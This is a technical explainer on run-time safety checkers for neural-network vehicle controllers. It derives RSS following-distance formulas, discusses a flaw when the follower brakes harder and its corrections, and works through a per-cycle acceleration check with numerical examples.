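# Run-time safety envelopes for untrusted vehicle controllers: checking braking distance before each action

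## What does it mean to put a safety envelope around an untrusted controller?

A run-time safety envelope limits what a vehicle's driving software can do while the vehicle is moving. The software proposes an action, such as accelerating at 2 m/s², and a much smaller program checks it before it reaches the engine or the brakes. If the action could leave the car unable to stop in time, the smaller program discards it and brakes instead. Aircraft have used similar systems for years. Cars now particularly need them because neural networks can turn camera images directly into driving commands, and nobody can yet fully prove that such a network is safe.

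The driving software is the *untrusted controller*. "Untrusted" means only that the safety argument does not rely on the software's inner workings, and the software may still be excellent. The small program is the *checker*, and the simple, verified action it substitutes, usually braking, is the *fallback*. Engineers also call the checker a monitor, a decision module or a safety filter, and many call the whole approach run time assurance.

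### The control loop

In a car under software control, sensors measure the car's speed and surroundings, the controller computes an action, and the engine, brakes and steering carry it out. The car travels on under that action until the cycle repeats. A current example of such a controller is Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, describe its inputs as the four latest images from each of four cameras, sampled ten times a second, plus the car's path over the past 1.6 seconds. The model first generates reasoning in words, then produces 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second of the next 6.4 seconds.

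During the waiting step, the car continues under the last command. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it covers three metres in a tenth of a second. The longest time that can pass before the controller acts again is the *control cycle*, written T. The actual interval may be shorter and may vary. In Alpamayo 1, longer reasoning takes more computing time and so delays the action. The hardware also adds variation. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that designers of graphics processors and deep-learning software optimise the average response time, not the worst one. A safety argument that required perfectly regular intervals would fail on such a machine. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, assume only that the controller acts at least once every T seconds.

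### Why not prove the controller itself safe?

An alternative to a safety envelope is to prove, before the car drives, that the controller will never propose a dangerous action. Road tests cannot prove this because they can cover only a finite number of the infinitely many conditions a car may meet. Formal verification can in principle, because it computes a guarantee for a whole set of inputs at once.

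Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for networks that steer from camera images. They used bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to compute a range that the output cannot leave. If the output range lies within safe limits, so does the response to every image in the input range, including images no camera has recorded. Because the computation grows with the size of the network, they trained a larger network to drive, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and verified only the small ones, which had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. These networks only steered, in a simulator, while a conventional controller held the car at 20 mph.

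Full-scale driving models are far outside that range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools and still call neural network verification "an open problem". The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks has 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The version of Alpamayo that Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) set out to shrink in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* has 10 billion, about seventy times as many. Comparing sizes also understates the gap, because the benchmark questions are narrow. One benchmark, proposed by a competing team, uses vision transformers, which are closer to the networks in current driving models, but these versions have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The tools must show that the network gives an image the same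 label when no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range.

Describing the inputs may be a bigger obstacle than size, and Ghalan and colleagues place the limit there. If a set of images is made broad enough to include the same road at night by letting every pixel vary freely, it also includes images that no camera could form, so a bound over that set gives little information about real driving. A full proof for a camera-driven car would need a mathematical description of every scene the car might encounter, and the proof would have to be redone after each round of training.

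Prebet and colleagues note that, where direct proof is feasible, a network with such a proof can run without a checker, and that the method works where no obvious fallback exists. They analyzed two highway-driving networks this way, but their specification covered positions, speeds and accelerations rather than camera images, which would be much harder to specify.

### Checking the answer instead

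Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the way around this problem with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they can prove correct and a fast one that they cannot. They can still use the fast one. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks the order in one pass through the finished list. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs or is replaced by a person.

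Driving has no such test, because nobody can look at a throttle command and confirm that it is the right one. Sha's solution checks a weaker condition, that the command leads to a state from which a simple, trusted controller can still recover. The checker rejects any command that might lead outside those states and allows the rest. For a car following another car, the check concerns the proposed acceleration, the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, rather than the controller's billions of parameters.

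The controller is thus a black box. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) emphasise two practical benefits of this in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when they change the controller. The black box can even be a person. In Sha's own example, a hospital patient presses a button for more morphine. No one can verify the patient, yet the pump must never deliver a lethal dose. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the mechanism does not replace having some confidence in the controller. A car whose software proposed something dangerous every few seconds might never crash, but it would keep braking.

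### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) credits Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" with describing it. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but comes with no guarantee, a verified safety controller that performs modestly and serves as the fallback, and a decision module, or checker, that switches between them. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller is based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. When the normal software is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary controller can handle.

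The safety of the whole system depends on the fallback controller. In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues call the states from which this controller can keep the system safe the *recoverable region*. They criticize engineers for commonly assuming this region instead of proving it, which loses every guarantee the architecture was meant to give. That seems right, because with an unverified fallback the car is only switching between two untrusted controllers.

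Bak and colleagues (2011) used Simplex as a *sandbox*, a computer security term for a confined space where an untrusted program can run without doing damage outside it. In one of their examples, a verified wrapper surrounded an off-road vehicle's unverified controller and could take over when a safety rule was at risk, so no one had to model or verify the controller itself.

Nesti and colleagues applied the same design to deep learning in 2025. They put the neural network in one compartment of a computer, under an ordinary operating system, and put the safety monitor and safe controller in another compartment that the first could not tamper with. One of their two test machines was a small wheeled rover driving down a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped it. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box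 in front of the rover, the stop command followed within one 100-millisecond cycle. When they simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, the caps limited the rover's speed and it finished the course. These tests are good evidence that the switching works on real hardware, but they don't prove that the rover cannot crash, because the team found the speed limits by experiment.

### Why the checker must look ahead

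The team's other machine was an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps balanced upright, with a cycle of 4 milliseconds. The monitor checked whether the pole's current state was inside the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues note that a single bad command could carry the pole out of the region before the next check, so the monitor ought to judge the predicted next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was tight and the failure never occurred in their experiments, which was a reasonable risk for a laboratory pendulum.

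For a car, a rule that forbids only collisions is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken the rule, but it will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and even very hard braking from that speed takes more than a hundred metres. The car stopped being safe more than two seconds earlier, at the last moment when braking would still have worked. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism of traditional software monitors, many of which step in only when a program is about to break its specification. In a physical system that may be too late, and the system keeps moving while the monitor computes.

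An alarm also works only if someone can respond to it. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a dive. The cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor shouted "recover" three times over the radio, to no effect. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That system projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with the terrain, so it acts while the manoeuvre can still succeed.

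Prebet and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a deliberately unrealistic car. Its distance from a wall is p, and its controller can set the velocity v directly, with instant effect; negative values of v take it towards the wall. The controller acts at least every T seconds. A proposed velocity is safe if

p + Tv > 0,

that is, if the car would still be short of the wall after holding that velocity for the whole control cycle. Take p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s. A proposal of −18 m/s leaves one metre to spare, and the checker accepts it. A proposal of −22 m/s would put the car through the wall, and the checker rejects it. If the next decision comes early, the car has moved less far and the conclusion still holds. After the accepted action has run its full half second, p is 1 m, and the checker will now pass only velocities above −2 m/s. Standing still is always among the permitted choices.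 The condition p > 0 is therefore an *invariant*: once true, it stays true after every further cycle, however long the trip.

A real car cannot stop instantly, so the gap remaining at the end of the cycle must be long enough to stop in. That length depends on the car's speed at that point and, in traffic, on how hard the car ahead might brake.

The check on a real car therefore has two stages. The checker first predicts where the proposed action could take the car if it stays in force for up to T seconds while the surrounding traffic does the worst that the model allows. It then predicts what happens if the fallback takes over from there. It accepts the action only if the car avoids a collision throughout. The term *model-predictive verification* describes this check, but it is not a well-established name. Model-predictive *control* uses predictions to choose actions, rather than only to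 accept or reject them. The *safety envelope* is the set of actions that are proved safe in a given situation. It contains many actions on an empty road and fewer as the car closes on a slow lorry, until little but braking remains.

The checker allows an action only if the fallback can still keep the car safe afterward. If the neural network's next proposal is unsafe, the checker discards it and the fallback takes over, so the checker doesn't need to predict what the network will do next.

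### What the guarantee covers

Prebet and colleagues prove that their car will not collide with another car, for a trip of any length. The proof assumes that the road is a single straight lane with another car ahead or behind, and that neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed. It also assumes that the controlled car can always brake with at least a certain force, that no car brakes harder than a certain maximum, and that the controller acts at least every T seconds. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple software, and that the simple software must run on time. The guarantee no longer holds if the real car or road differs far enough from the model.

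Within those assumptions, the envelope guarantees only that the car will not collide. A car that never leaves its parking space meets that guarantee, and so does one that takes the wrong exit or lurches because the checker keeps switching between the network's acceleration and full braking, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. Designers can add some requirements about progress, but each needs its own specification and proof. Maderbacher and colleagues, for example, enforce one on a pair of water tanks, where a tank that runs low must refill within 30 time units.

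Comfort and progress can still determine whether a safety system protects anyone, because users may switch off a system that interferes needlessly. For this reason, the developers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions", the project's purpose, last. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to switch the system off.

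## How much distance does a car need to stop safely behind another?

To decide whether a car can still stop in time, the checker can calculate the distance needed to stop from the speeds of the two cars, a response time and a few limits on how hard cars accelerate and brake.

### One car braking

Suppose a car travels at speed v and brakes with a constant deceleration b. Its speed drops by b every second, so it stops after v/b seconds. Because the speed falls evenly from v to zero, its average over that time is v/2. Multiplying the time by the average speed gives the stopping distance:

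v²/(2b)

From 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car braking at 5 m/s² takes 5 seconds to stop and covers 62.5 m. At half that speed it needs a quarter of the distance, about 15.6 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Real brakes don't slow a car this evenly. The formula still gives an upper limit on the stopping distance if b is a deceleration the car can always achieve, since braking harder than b only shortens the stop. So b stands for the car's *guaranteed braking*, which may be well below what the car can achieve in good conditions.

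The car also keeps moving before the brakes take hold. If it travels at constant speed v for a response time of ρ seconds, the total distance is vρ + v²/(2b). The British Highway Code's stopping distances follow the same formula. Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* gives them as v + v²/20 feet, with v in miles per hour, which implies a thinking time of about two thirds of a second and a deceleration of about 6.6 m/s². The thinking time is probably too short. *new figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances*, an article by the road-safety charity Brake, cites a Transport Research Laboratory estimate that drivers take 1.5 seconds on average, which adds 25 m to the Code's stopping distance from 70 mph.

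Software can respond faster than that, but not instantly. If the car ahead starts braking just after the controller has acted, up to a full control cycle passes before the controller can react. The brakes then need time to reach full force. Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, count this lag as part of the response time and set it at 0.4 seconds in one of their examples.

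### Two cars braking

A car that follows another doesn't need its whole stopping distance as a gap, because the car ahead can't stop on the spot either. Let u be the speed of the car ahead and B the hardest braking that the follower assumes it capable of. The car ahead then travels at least u²/(2B) before it stops, and the follower can use that stretch of road too. If both cars brake at the same instant, comparing the points where they come to rest gives the gap needed between their bumpers:

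v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

The running example is a car travelling at v = 25 m/s behind one at u = 20 m/s. The follower brakes at b = 5 m/s² and the car ahead at B = 8 m/s². The follower needs 62.5 m to stop and the car ahead needs 25 m, so the gap must be at least 37.5 m.

Both braking values are cautious, because the calculation uses a modest rate for the following car and a high one for the car ahead. If both rates were set to 5 m/s², the formula would give 22.5 m, and the following car could crash if the car ahead braked any harder.

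### The RSS formula

The best-known version of this calculation includes the response time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that engineers could verify. They called the result *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, and the first of its five rules is not to hit someone from behind.

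RSS defines a safe gap by describing a bad moment. The car ahead suddenly brakes at up to B. For the whole response time ρ, the following car accelerates at up to A, the greatest acceleration that the rules allow for. It then brakes at b or harder until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars don't collide at any point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the smallest such gap as

d = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

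and replace any negative result with zero. In the running example, let the response time be 0.5 s and A be 2 m/s². The terms then work out as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | distance covered in the response time at the current speed | 12.5 m |
| ½Aρ² | extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.25 m |
| (v + Aρ)²/(2b) | braking distance from the higher speed, 26 m/s | 67.6 m |
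| −u²/(2B) | stopping distance of the car ahead, subtracted | −25 m |
| d | gap needed | 55.35 m |

The car ahead stops after 2.5 seconds, while the follower is still travelling at 16 m/s and needs another 3.2 seconds to stop. If the initial gap was exactly 55.35 m and the formula's worst case occurs, the cars stop with no space between them. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, therefore suggests adding a tolerance, which lawmakers could set.

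Braun wrote mainly to correct a slip in the first version of the RSS paper. That version calculated the distance travelled during the response time as if the car were already moving at the speed it reaches at the end. This made the distance too long by ½Aρ², a harmless 25 cm in the running example. Thusitha Parakrama, an engineer at a parts supplier, had spotted the mistake and posted about it on LinkedIn.

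Mobileye compares the formula with the two-second rule taught to new drivers. For a car travelling at 25 m/s, that rule gives a gap of 50 m regardless of the speed of the car ahead. With the example's values, the RSS gap is 41.3 m if the car ahead is also travelling at 25 m/s, 55.35 m if it is travelling at 20 m/s, and 80.35 m if it is stationary. A fixed time gap is therefore longer than necessary in steadily moving traffic and too short when the follower is closing quickly.

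Researchers still build on the formula. *VLM-CASE* (2026), for example, keeps all four terms and adds a margin that grows as the car's view of the road ahead gets worse.

### Why assume that the follower accelerates?

The following car may speed up during its response time, even though the car in front is braking, because it has not yet reacted to the braking. Its controller may have ordered an acceleration just before the braking began, and the car may still be carrying it out.

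*SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, instead uses a safe distance based on German traffic law, in which the follower holds a constant speed while it reacts. In the running example this gives 50 m, so the RSS assumption that the follower accelerates adds 5.35 m. Of this, 5.1 m arises because the car starts braking from 26 m/s instead of 25, and the rest is extra distance covered during the half-second reaction.

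The required gap grows steeply with the response time. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, gives the example of two cars driving at 50 km/h with a response time of 2 seconds. Allowing for the follower to accelerate at about 4 m/s² doubles the gap from 40 m to about 80 m. Intel considered using the car's planned acceleration instead, so that a car that wasn't going to speed up could follow more closely, but decided against it. The software would also have to account for unintended acceleration, such as when the car rolls downhill. And if regulators adopted the formula as a rule, the distance would apply regardless of the planned acceleration.

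An untrusted controller is an even better reason to reject that shortcut, because the checker would have to rely on the controller's own report of its planned actions. The checker can, however, use the proposed acceleration in place of A.

Sidorenko and colleagues show that the required gap grows with the acceleration assumed, so a gap calculated for the greatest possible acceleration is also safe for any lower one. They extend this result to accelerations that change over time. If engineers can't calculate a controller's exact acceleration during the response time, they can use a simpler curve that is never lower than the real acceleration. The resulting gap is safe, and it gets shorter the closer the curve is to the real acceleration.

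A simple way to shorten the required gap is to account for the car's top speed. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues set A to zero when the car is at that speed, since it can't accelerate any further. When the car is just below top speed and would reach it within the response time, they keep the full value of A and accept a gap somewhat longer than necessary.

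### How pessimistic should the numbers be?

The formula's guarantee depends on the values put into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this for B in particular, because a following car cannot know how good the brakes of the car ahead are. If the car ahead brakes harder than B, the guarantee fails. A very large B avoids this, but it shrinks the subtracted term towards zero, so the follower has to treat every moving car as though it were parked. In the running example, the gap would approach 80.35 m, which is too long for normal traffic to flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should settle on reasonable values, which would also tell each driver what to expect of the others.

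Intel suggests a response time of 1 second, A = 3.5, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s² as a cautious starting point. The two braking values are a rule of thumb from German driving schools. With all four values, the car in the running example would need a gap of 103.3 m, nearly twice the original 55.35 m. Intel also notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Raising only B to 12 m/s² in the original example lengthens the gap to 63.7 m.

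The values in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, are less cautious. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists them as a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the follower and 7 m/s² for the car ahead, and a 2 m gap once both cars have stopped. If the follower holds its speed during the reaction time, these values give a safe distance of 44.3 m for the same two cars. The choice of parameters alone can therefore more than double the distance, which matters far more than the disagreement over whether the follower accelerates.

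### When the follower has the better brakes

All these calculations compare where the two cars stop. To avoid a collision, the rear car must also stay behind the front car the whole time they are braking, and the RSS formula doesn't always ensure that.

In their proof of the formula, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if the cars ever reach the same speed, the one in front slows faster from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and checking those two moments is enough. This argument is correct if the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the hardest braking of the car ahead, b < B. The proof uses that condition, but the statement of the formula leaves it out.

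Suppose a car with good brakes is catching up with a heavily loaded lorry. The car travels at v = 30 m/s and brakes at b = 8 m/s², while the lorry travels at u = 20 m/s and brakes at B = 4 m/s². With no response time, the car needs 56.25 m to stop and the lorry needs 50 m, so the formula gives a gap of 6.25 m. The table tracks the two vehicles from that starting gap, and its arithmetic assumes they could pass through each other.

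| Time | Speed of car | Speed of lorry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 6.25 m |
| 0.73 s | 24.1 m/s | 17.1 m/s | 0 m |
| 2.5 s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | −6.25 m |
| 3.75 s | 0 m/s | 5 m/s | −3.1 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m |

The car's calculated stopping point is just behind the lorry, as the formula predicts, but on a real road the car would hit the lorry after about 0.73 seconds, while travelling 7 m/s faster than the lorry.

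The gap is smallest when the speeds match, and the stopping-distance formula gives the shrinkage up to that point. Seen from the lorry, the car approaches at v − u = 10 m/s and slows at b − B = 4 m/s². Before the approach ends, it therefore gains

(v − u)²/(2(b − B))

which is 12.5 m, twice the gap that the RSS formula gives.

Cautious engineering can lead to this case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a robotic car brakes more effectively than a typical human driver, so b can be larger for it. If a manufacturer raises b for this reason but leaves B unchanged, b may exceed B, and the formula is then no longer reliable.

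### The correction

Before RSS existed, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) gave a solution for cars that react instantly. Its analysis of two braking cars was confirmed by a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. If the follower can stop before the point where the rear bumper of the car ahead is now, no collision is possible. If the follower's stopping point lies at or beyond that of the car ahead, a collision is certain. Otherwise, the cars collide only if the follower is faster, brakes harder and would stop first, and the gap is no larger than (v − u)²/(2(b − B)).

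Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found the problem in RSS itself while modelling braking cars for a project to validate it. They kept the original formula for most situations and added a closest-approach calculation for when the follower brakes harder than the lead car and is moving faster than it at the end of the response time.

Sidorenko and colleagues, who worked in Halmstad, Lund and Karlsruhe, found that this repair lacked a condition. The follower must also be the one that would stop first. Write v₁ = v + Aρ and u₁ = u − Bρ for the two speeds at the end of the response time, when the car ahead is still moving. If b > B and v₁ lies between u₁ and (b/B)u₁, the gap needed is

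(v − u)ρ + ½(A + B)ρ² + (v₁ − u₁)²/(2(b − B))

The first two terms are the distance the follower gains during the response time, and the last term is the distance it gains from then until the speeds match. In every other situation, the RSS formula is correct.

The upper limit on v₁ expresses the missing condition. If the car ahead stops first, the two speeds match only when both cars have stopped. The equations for steady braking don't account for a car staying still once it has stopped, so they give a "matching speed" at which both cars would be rolling backwards. The distance calculated for that imaginary moment is safe but too long. In an example from Sidorenko and colleagues, the car ahead travels at 18 m/s and the follower at 15 m/s while accelerating at 3 m/s². For response times between 0.45 and 1.3 seconds, the RSS distance is too short. At 2 seconds, the RSS distance of 32.2 m is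 correct again, while the 2019 repair gives 38.2 m.

The more recent *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits the same condition. It generates dangerous traffic situations for testing driving software and aims to keep only those in which a crash is still avoidable. To find the limit of what braking can achieve, it takes the larger of the difference in stopping distances and the closest-approach distance. Rizaldi and colleagues had proved that the closest-approach distance is always at least as large as the other when the follower brakes harder. As written, the test can therefore classify a gap as too short to avoid a crash when braking alone would have been enough.

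The RSS formula's shortfall depends on how much earlier the follower would stop. For the car and the lorry without a response time, the stopping times differ by 1.25 s and the shortfall is 6.25 m. With a response time of 0.5 s and A = 2 m/s², the difference halves and the shortfall drops to a quarter. The RSS formula then gives 25.3 m and the corrected one 26.9 m. A slower response can therefore make the error much smaller, but 1.6 m is still enough for a crash.

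Designers can also avoid the problem by always assuming that the car ahead brakes at least as hard as their own. Prebet and colleagues build this assumption into their model, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) makes it a precondition of its computer-checked proof of the RSS distance. The assumption is safe even when it is false, because the gap to a lorry that brakes more gently than assumed is never smaller than predicted.

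Raising B from 4 to 8 m/s² lengthens the gap that the car keeps behind the lorry to 31.25 m, when 12.5 m would be enough. The longer gap seems worthwhile for an ordinary car that has no information about the brakes of the vehicle in front. The exact correction is more useful to vehicles that drive close together and have data on each other's braking limits, such as lorries in a convoy linked by radio. In the running example b is 5 and B is 8, so the RSS formula holds unchanged and the gap remains 55.35 m.

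## How does the checker decide whether a proposed acceleration is safe?

In every control cycle, the checker repeats the RSS calculation from the previous section, but replaces the maximum acceleration A with the acceleration a that the controller just proposed.

The checker tests the same command that it passes to the engine or the brakes, but the check relies on the car carrying out that command. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011), whose safety condition has almost the same form, assumes for simplicity that a new acceleration takes effect instantly.

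### Predicting where both cars stop

The test has four steps:

1. Move the controlled car forward for one full control cycle at the proposed acceleration. It covers vT + ½aT² and ends the cycle at speed v + aT.
2. From then on, let it brake at b until it stops. This takes a further (v + aT)²/(2b).
3. Let the car ahead brake at B from the very start, so that it stops after u²/(2B).
4. Accept the proposal only if the controlled car would stop short of the other car, which means that

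d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Suppose that the car in the running example is 52 m behind the car ahead, that T is 0.5 s, and that the controller proposes to coast (here, to hold a steady speed, a = 0). The car would travel 12.5 m during the cycle and another 62.5 m while braking, 75 m in all. The car ahead would stop after 25 m. The required gap is therefore 50 m, so the checker accepts the proposal. In the worst case, the cars would stop 2 m apart.

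The second step assumes only the fallback, braking at b, because the checker can always impose it at the next decision. The third step assumes the worst that the car ahead can do, which is to brake immediately. If it waited half a second before braking, it would stop 10 m further on, leaving that much more room.

Prebet and colleagues write the right-hand side in another form, which is algebraically the same and easier to interpret:

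v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) + (1 + a/b)(vT + ½aT²)

The first two terms give the gap needed if the car starts braking at once, which is 37.5 m in the example. The last term is the extra gap needed if braking starts one cycle later. If the car coasts, the extra gap equals the distance it covers in the cycle. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², the extra gap is 1.4 times the distance covered, because the car must also lose the speed it gains. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s², the extra gap is 0.6 times the distance covered. If it brakes at 5 m/s², no extra gap is needed, since the car is already braking as hard as the calculation requires.

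### Two situations where the formula goes wrong

The formula gives too small a gap for some braking commands, so the condition that Prebet and colleagues prove has three cases.

| Proposed action | The gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Brake at b or harder (a ≤ −b) | v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) |
| Brake more gently than b, but stop before the cycle ends (a > −b and v + aT < 0) | v²/(−2a) − u²/(2B) |
| Anything else | vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B) |

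If the controller proposes to brake at 8 m/s², the factor (1 + a/b) becomes negative and the general formula gives a required gap of only 30.6 m. That figure assumes the car brakes at 8 m/s² for the full half second. But only 5 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, and the next decision may come sooner and end the hard braking. The condition therefore does not reduce the required gap for braking harder than b, and the gap stays at 37.5 m.

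The other problem arises at walking pace. Suppose a car creeping towards a stationary queue at 1 m/s proposes to brake at 3 m/s². It will stop in a third of a second, after moving 17 cm. The general formula continues the same deceleration to the end of the half-second cycle, when the car would be rolling backwards at 0.5 m/s, and gives a distance of 15 cm. With a one-second cycle it would give minus 10 cm. A similar imaginary reversal made the 2019 repair of the RSS formula too cautious, but here it makes the formula underestimate the stopping distance, which is dangerous. The condition avoids this error by using the car's real stopping distance at the proposed deceleration.

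The formulas for neighbouring cases agree at the boundary between them, so the required gap does not jump when a controller gradually changes its proposed acceleration.

### Translating the published condition

Prebet and colleagues write braking as negative acceleration, so the signs in their paper differ from those used here. Their B_min is −b (−5 m/s² in the running example), and their B_max is −B (−8 m/s²). "Min" and "max" refer to the strength of the braking, so B_max is the smaller number. Their stopping point for a braking car, x − v²/(2a), is ahead of the car because a is negative. They also treat each car as a point with a length L, so the bumper-to-bumper gap d is the distance between the two points minus L.

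In this notation, their assumption B_max ≤ B_min means that B is at least b. This holds in the model because B limits the braking of every car on the road, including the controlled car, whose guaranteed braking b can't exceed its strongest braking. Loos and colleagues make the same assumption, and they keep the two values separate because expecting all cars to brake equally hard would be unrealistic.

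The test depends on this assumption because it compares only where the cars stop. If the follower has better brakes, the test can miss a collision that happens before they stop, as in the previous section's example of the car and the loaded lorry.

### Four proposals at 52 metres

The table applies the test to the running example, with v = 25 m/s, u = 20 m/s and a gap of 52 m.

| Proposal | Distance in the cycle | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Gap needed | Verdict |
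|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, a = 2 | 12.75 m | 26 m/s | 67.6 m | 55.35 m | Reject |
| Coast, a = 0 | 12.5 m | 25 m/s | 62.5 m | 50.00 m | Accept |
| Brake gently, a = −2 | 12.25 m | 24 m/s | 57.6 m | 44.85 m | Accept |
| Brake at b, a = −5 | 11.9 m | 22.5 m/s | 50.6 m | 37.50 m | Accept |

The gap needed to accelerate is the RSS distance from the previous section, because the proposed acceleration happens to equal A and the control cycle equals the response time. Accelerating harder never reduces the gap needed, so the safety envelope is an unbroken range with a single upper limit. For a gap of 52 m, that limit is just over 0.75 m/s².

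The condition that Loos and colleagues proved fourteen years earlier is coarser because it always assumes acceleration at A, whatever the controller proposes. If the gap exceeds 55.35 m, the car may do anything its engine and brakes allow. Otherwise, a moving car must brake at b or harder. At 52 m, their controller would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more, although coasting is safe.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines the ideal checker as one that disables an action exactly when allowing it would make it impossible to guarantee safety. The three-case condition comes very close to that. For almost every proposal it rejects, the cars could touch or collide within the model if the car ahead brakes fully, the next decision comes as late as possible, and the brakes deliver only b. The exceptions occur near the car's top speed, where the formula assumes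 more acceleration than the car can produce. The remaining caution comes from the values of b, B and T, so a better formula wouldn't remove it.

Some research models use a simpler test that tracks only the gap and the closing speed. In the example, the car closes at 5 m/s and can slow at 5 m/s², so this test requires only 2.5 m. That distance is correct if the car ahead holds its speed, or if the follower can always brake 5 m/s² harder than the car ahead. It is far too short if the car ahead makes an emergency stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses a test of this kind for a simulated cruise controller that can change the closing speed at up to 100 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s, its stopping distance is about 13 cm. This is harmless in a benchmark for comparing methods, but it isn't a realistic following distance.

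### The next cycle

The controller coasts when the gap is 52 m, and the car ahead starts braking at 8 m/s² at that moment. Half a second later, the car ahead has travelled 9 m and slowed to 16 m/s. The follower has travelled 12.5 m and is still travelling at 25 m/s, so the gap is 48.5 m.

The checker now runs the same test with the new numbers. The car ahead needs only 16 m to stop from its lower speed, so the follower has less road to use. The checker rejects coasting for another cycle, which would need a gap of 59 m, and braking at 2 m/s², which would need 53.85 m. It accepts braking at 5 m/s², which needs 46.5 m. It rejects any braking gentler than about 4.2 m/s².

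The follower had 2 m to spare when it began to coast, and it still has 2 m if it now brakes at b. The margin is unchanged because the first test had already allowed for these events. If the car ahead does anything less severe, the margin grows. Braking at b therefore passes every test after an accepted action, so the checker always has a safe command available.

Loos and colleagues distinguish two conditions. The first is that the car is *safely behind* another, meaning it could avoid a collision by braking at b immediately. This invariant must hold at all times. The second is that the car will still be safely behind after carrying out a proposed action for a whole cycle. At 52 m, the car in the running example is safely behind with 14.5 m to spare, but accelerating would use up more than that and so fails the second condition.

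The car ahead usually doesn't brake. If it had kept going at 20 m/s, the gap after the first cycle would have been 49.5 m. Coasting requires a gap of 50 m, so the checker would reject it, but it would accept braking at only 0.2 m/s². A driver would barely notice the difference between the two, but whether passengers notice the rejection depends on what the system does with the rejected command.

### Cars behind

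Prebet and colleagues also give a condition for a controlled car with another car behind it. They derive it by describing both cars from the viewpoint of an observer moving at the top speed V. To that observer, a car that speeds up to V is slowing to a stop, so the same algebra applies. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates as hard as possible, and the controlled car's fallback is to accelerate too. If V is 30 m/s, the controlled car is moving at 20 m/s and the car behind at 25 m/s, and both accelerate at 2 m/s², the gap must exceed 18.75 m.

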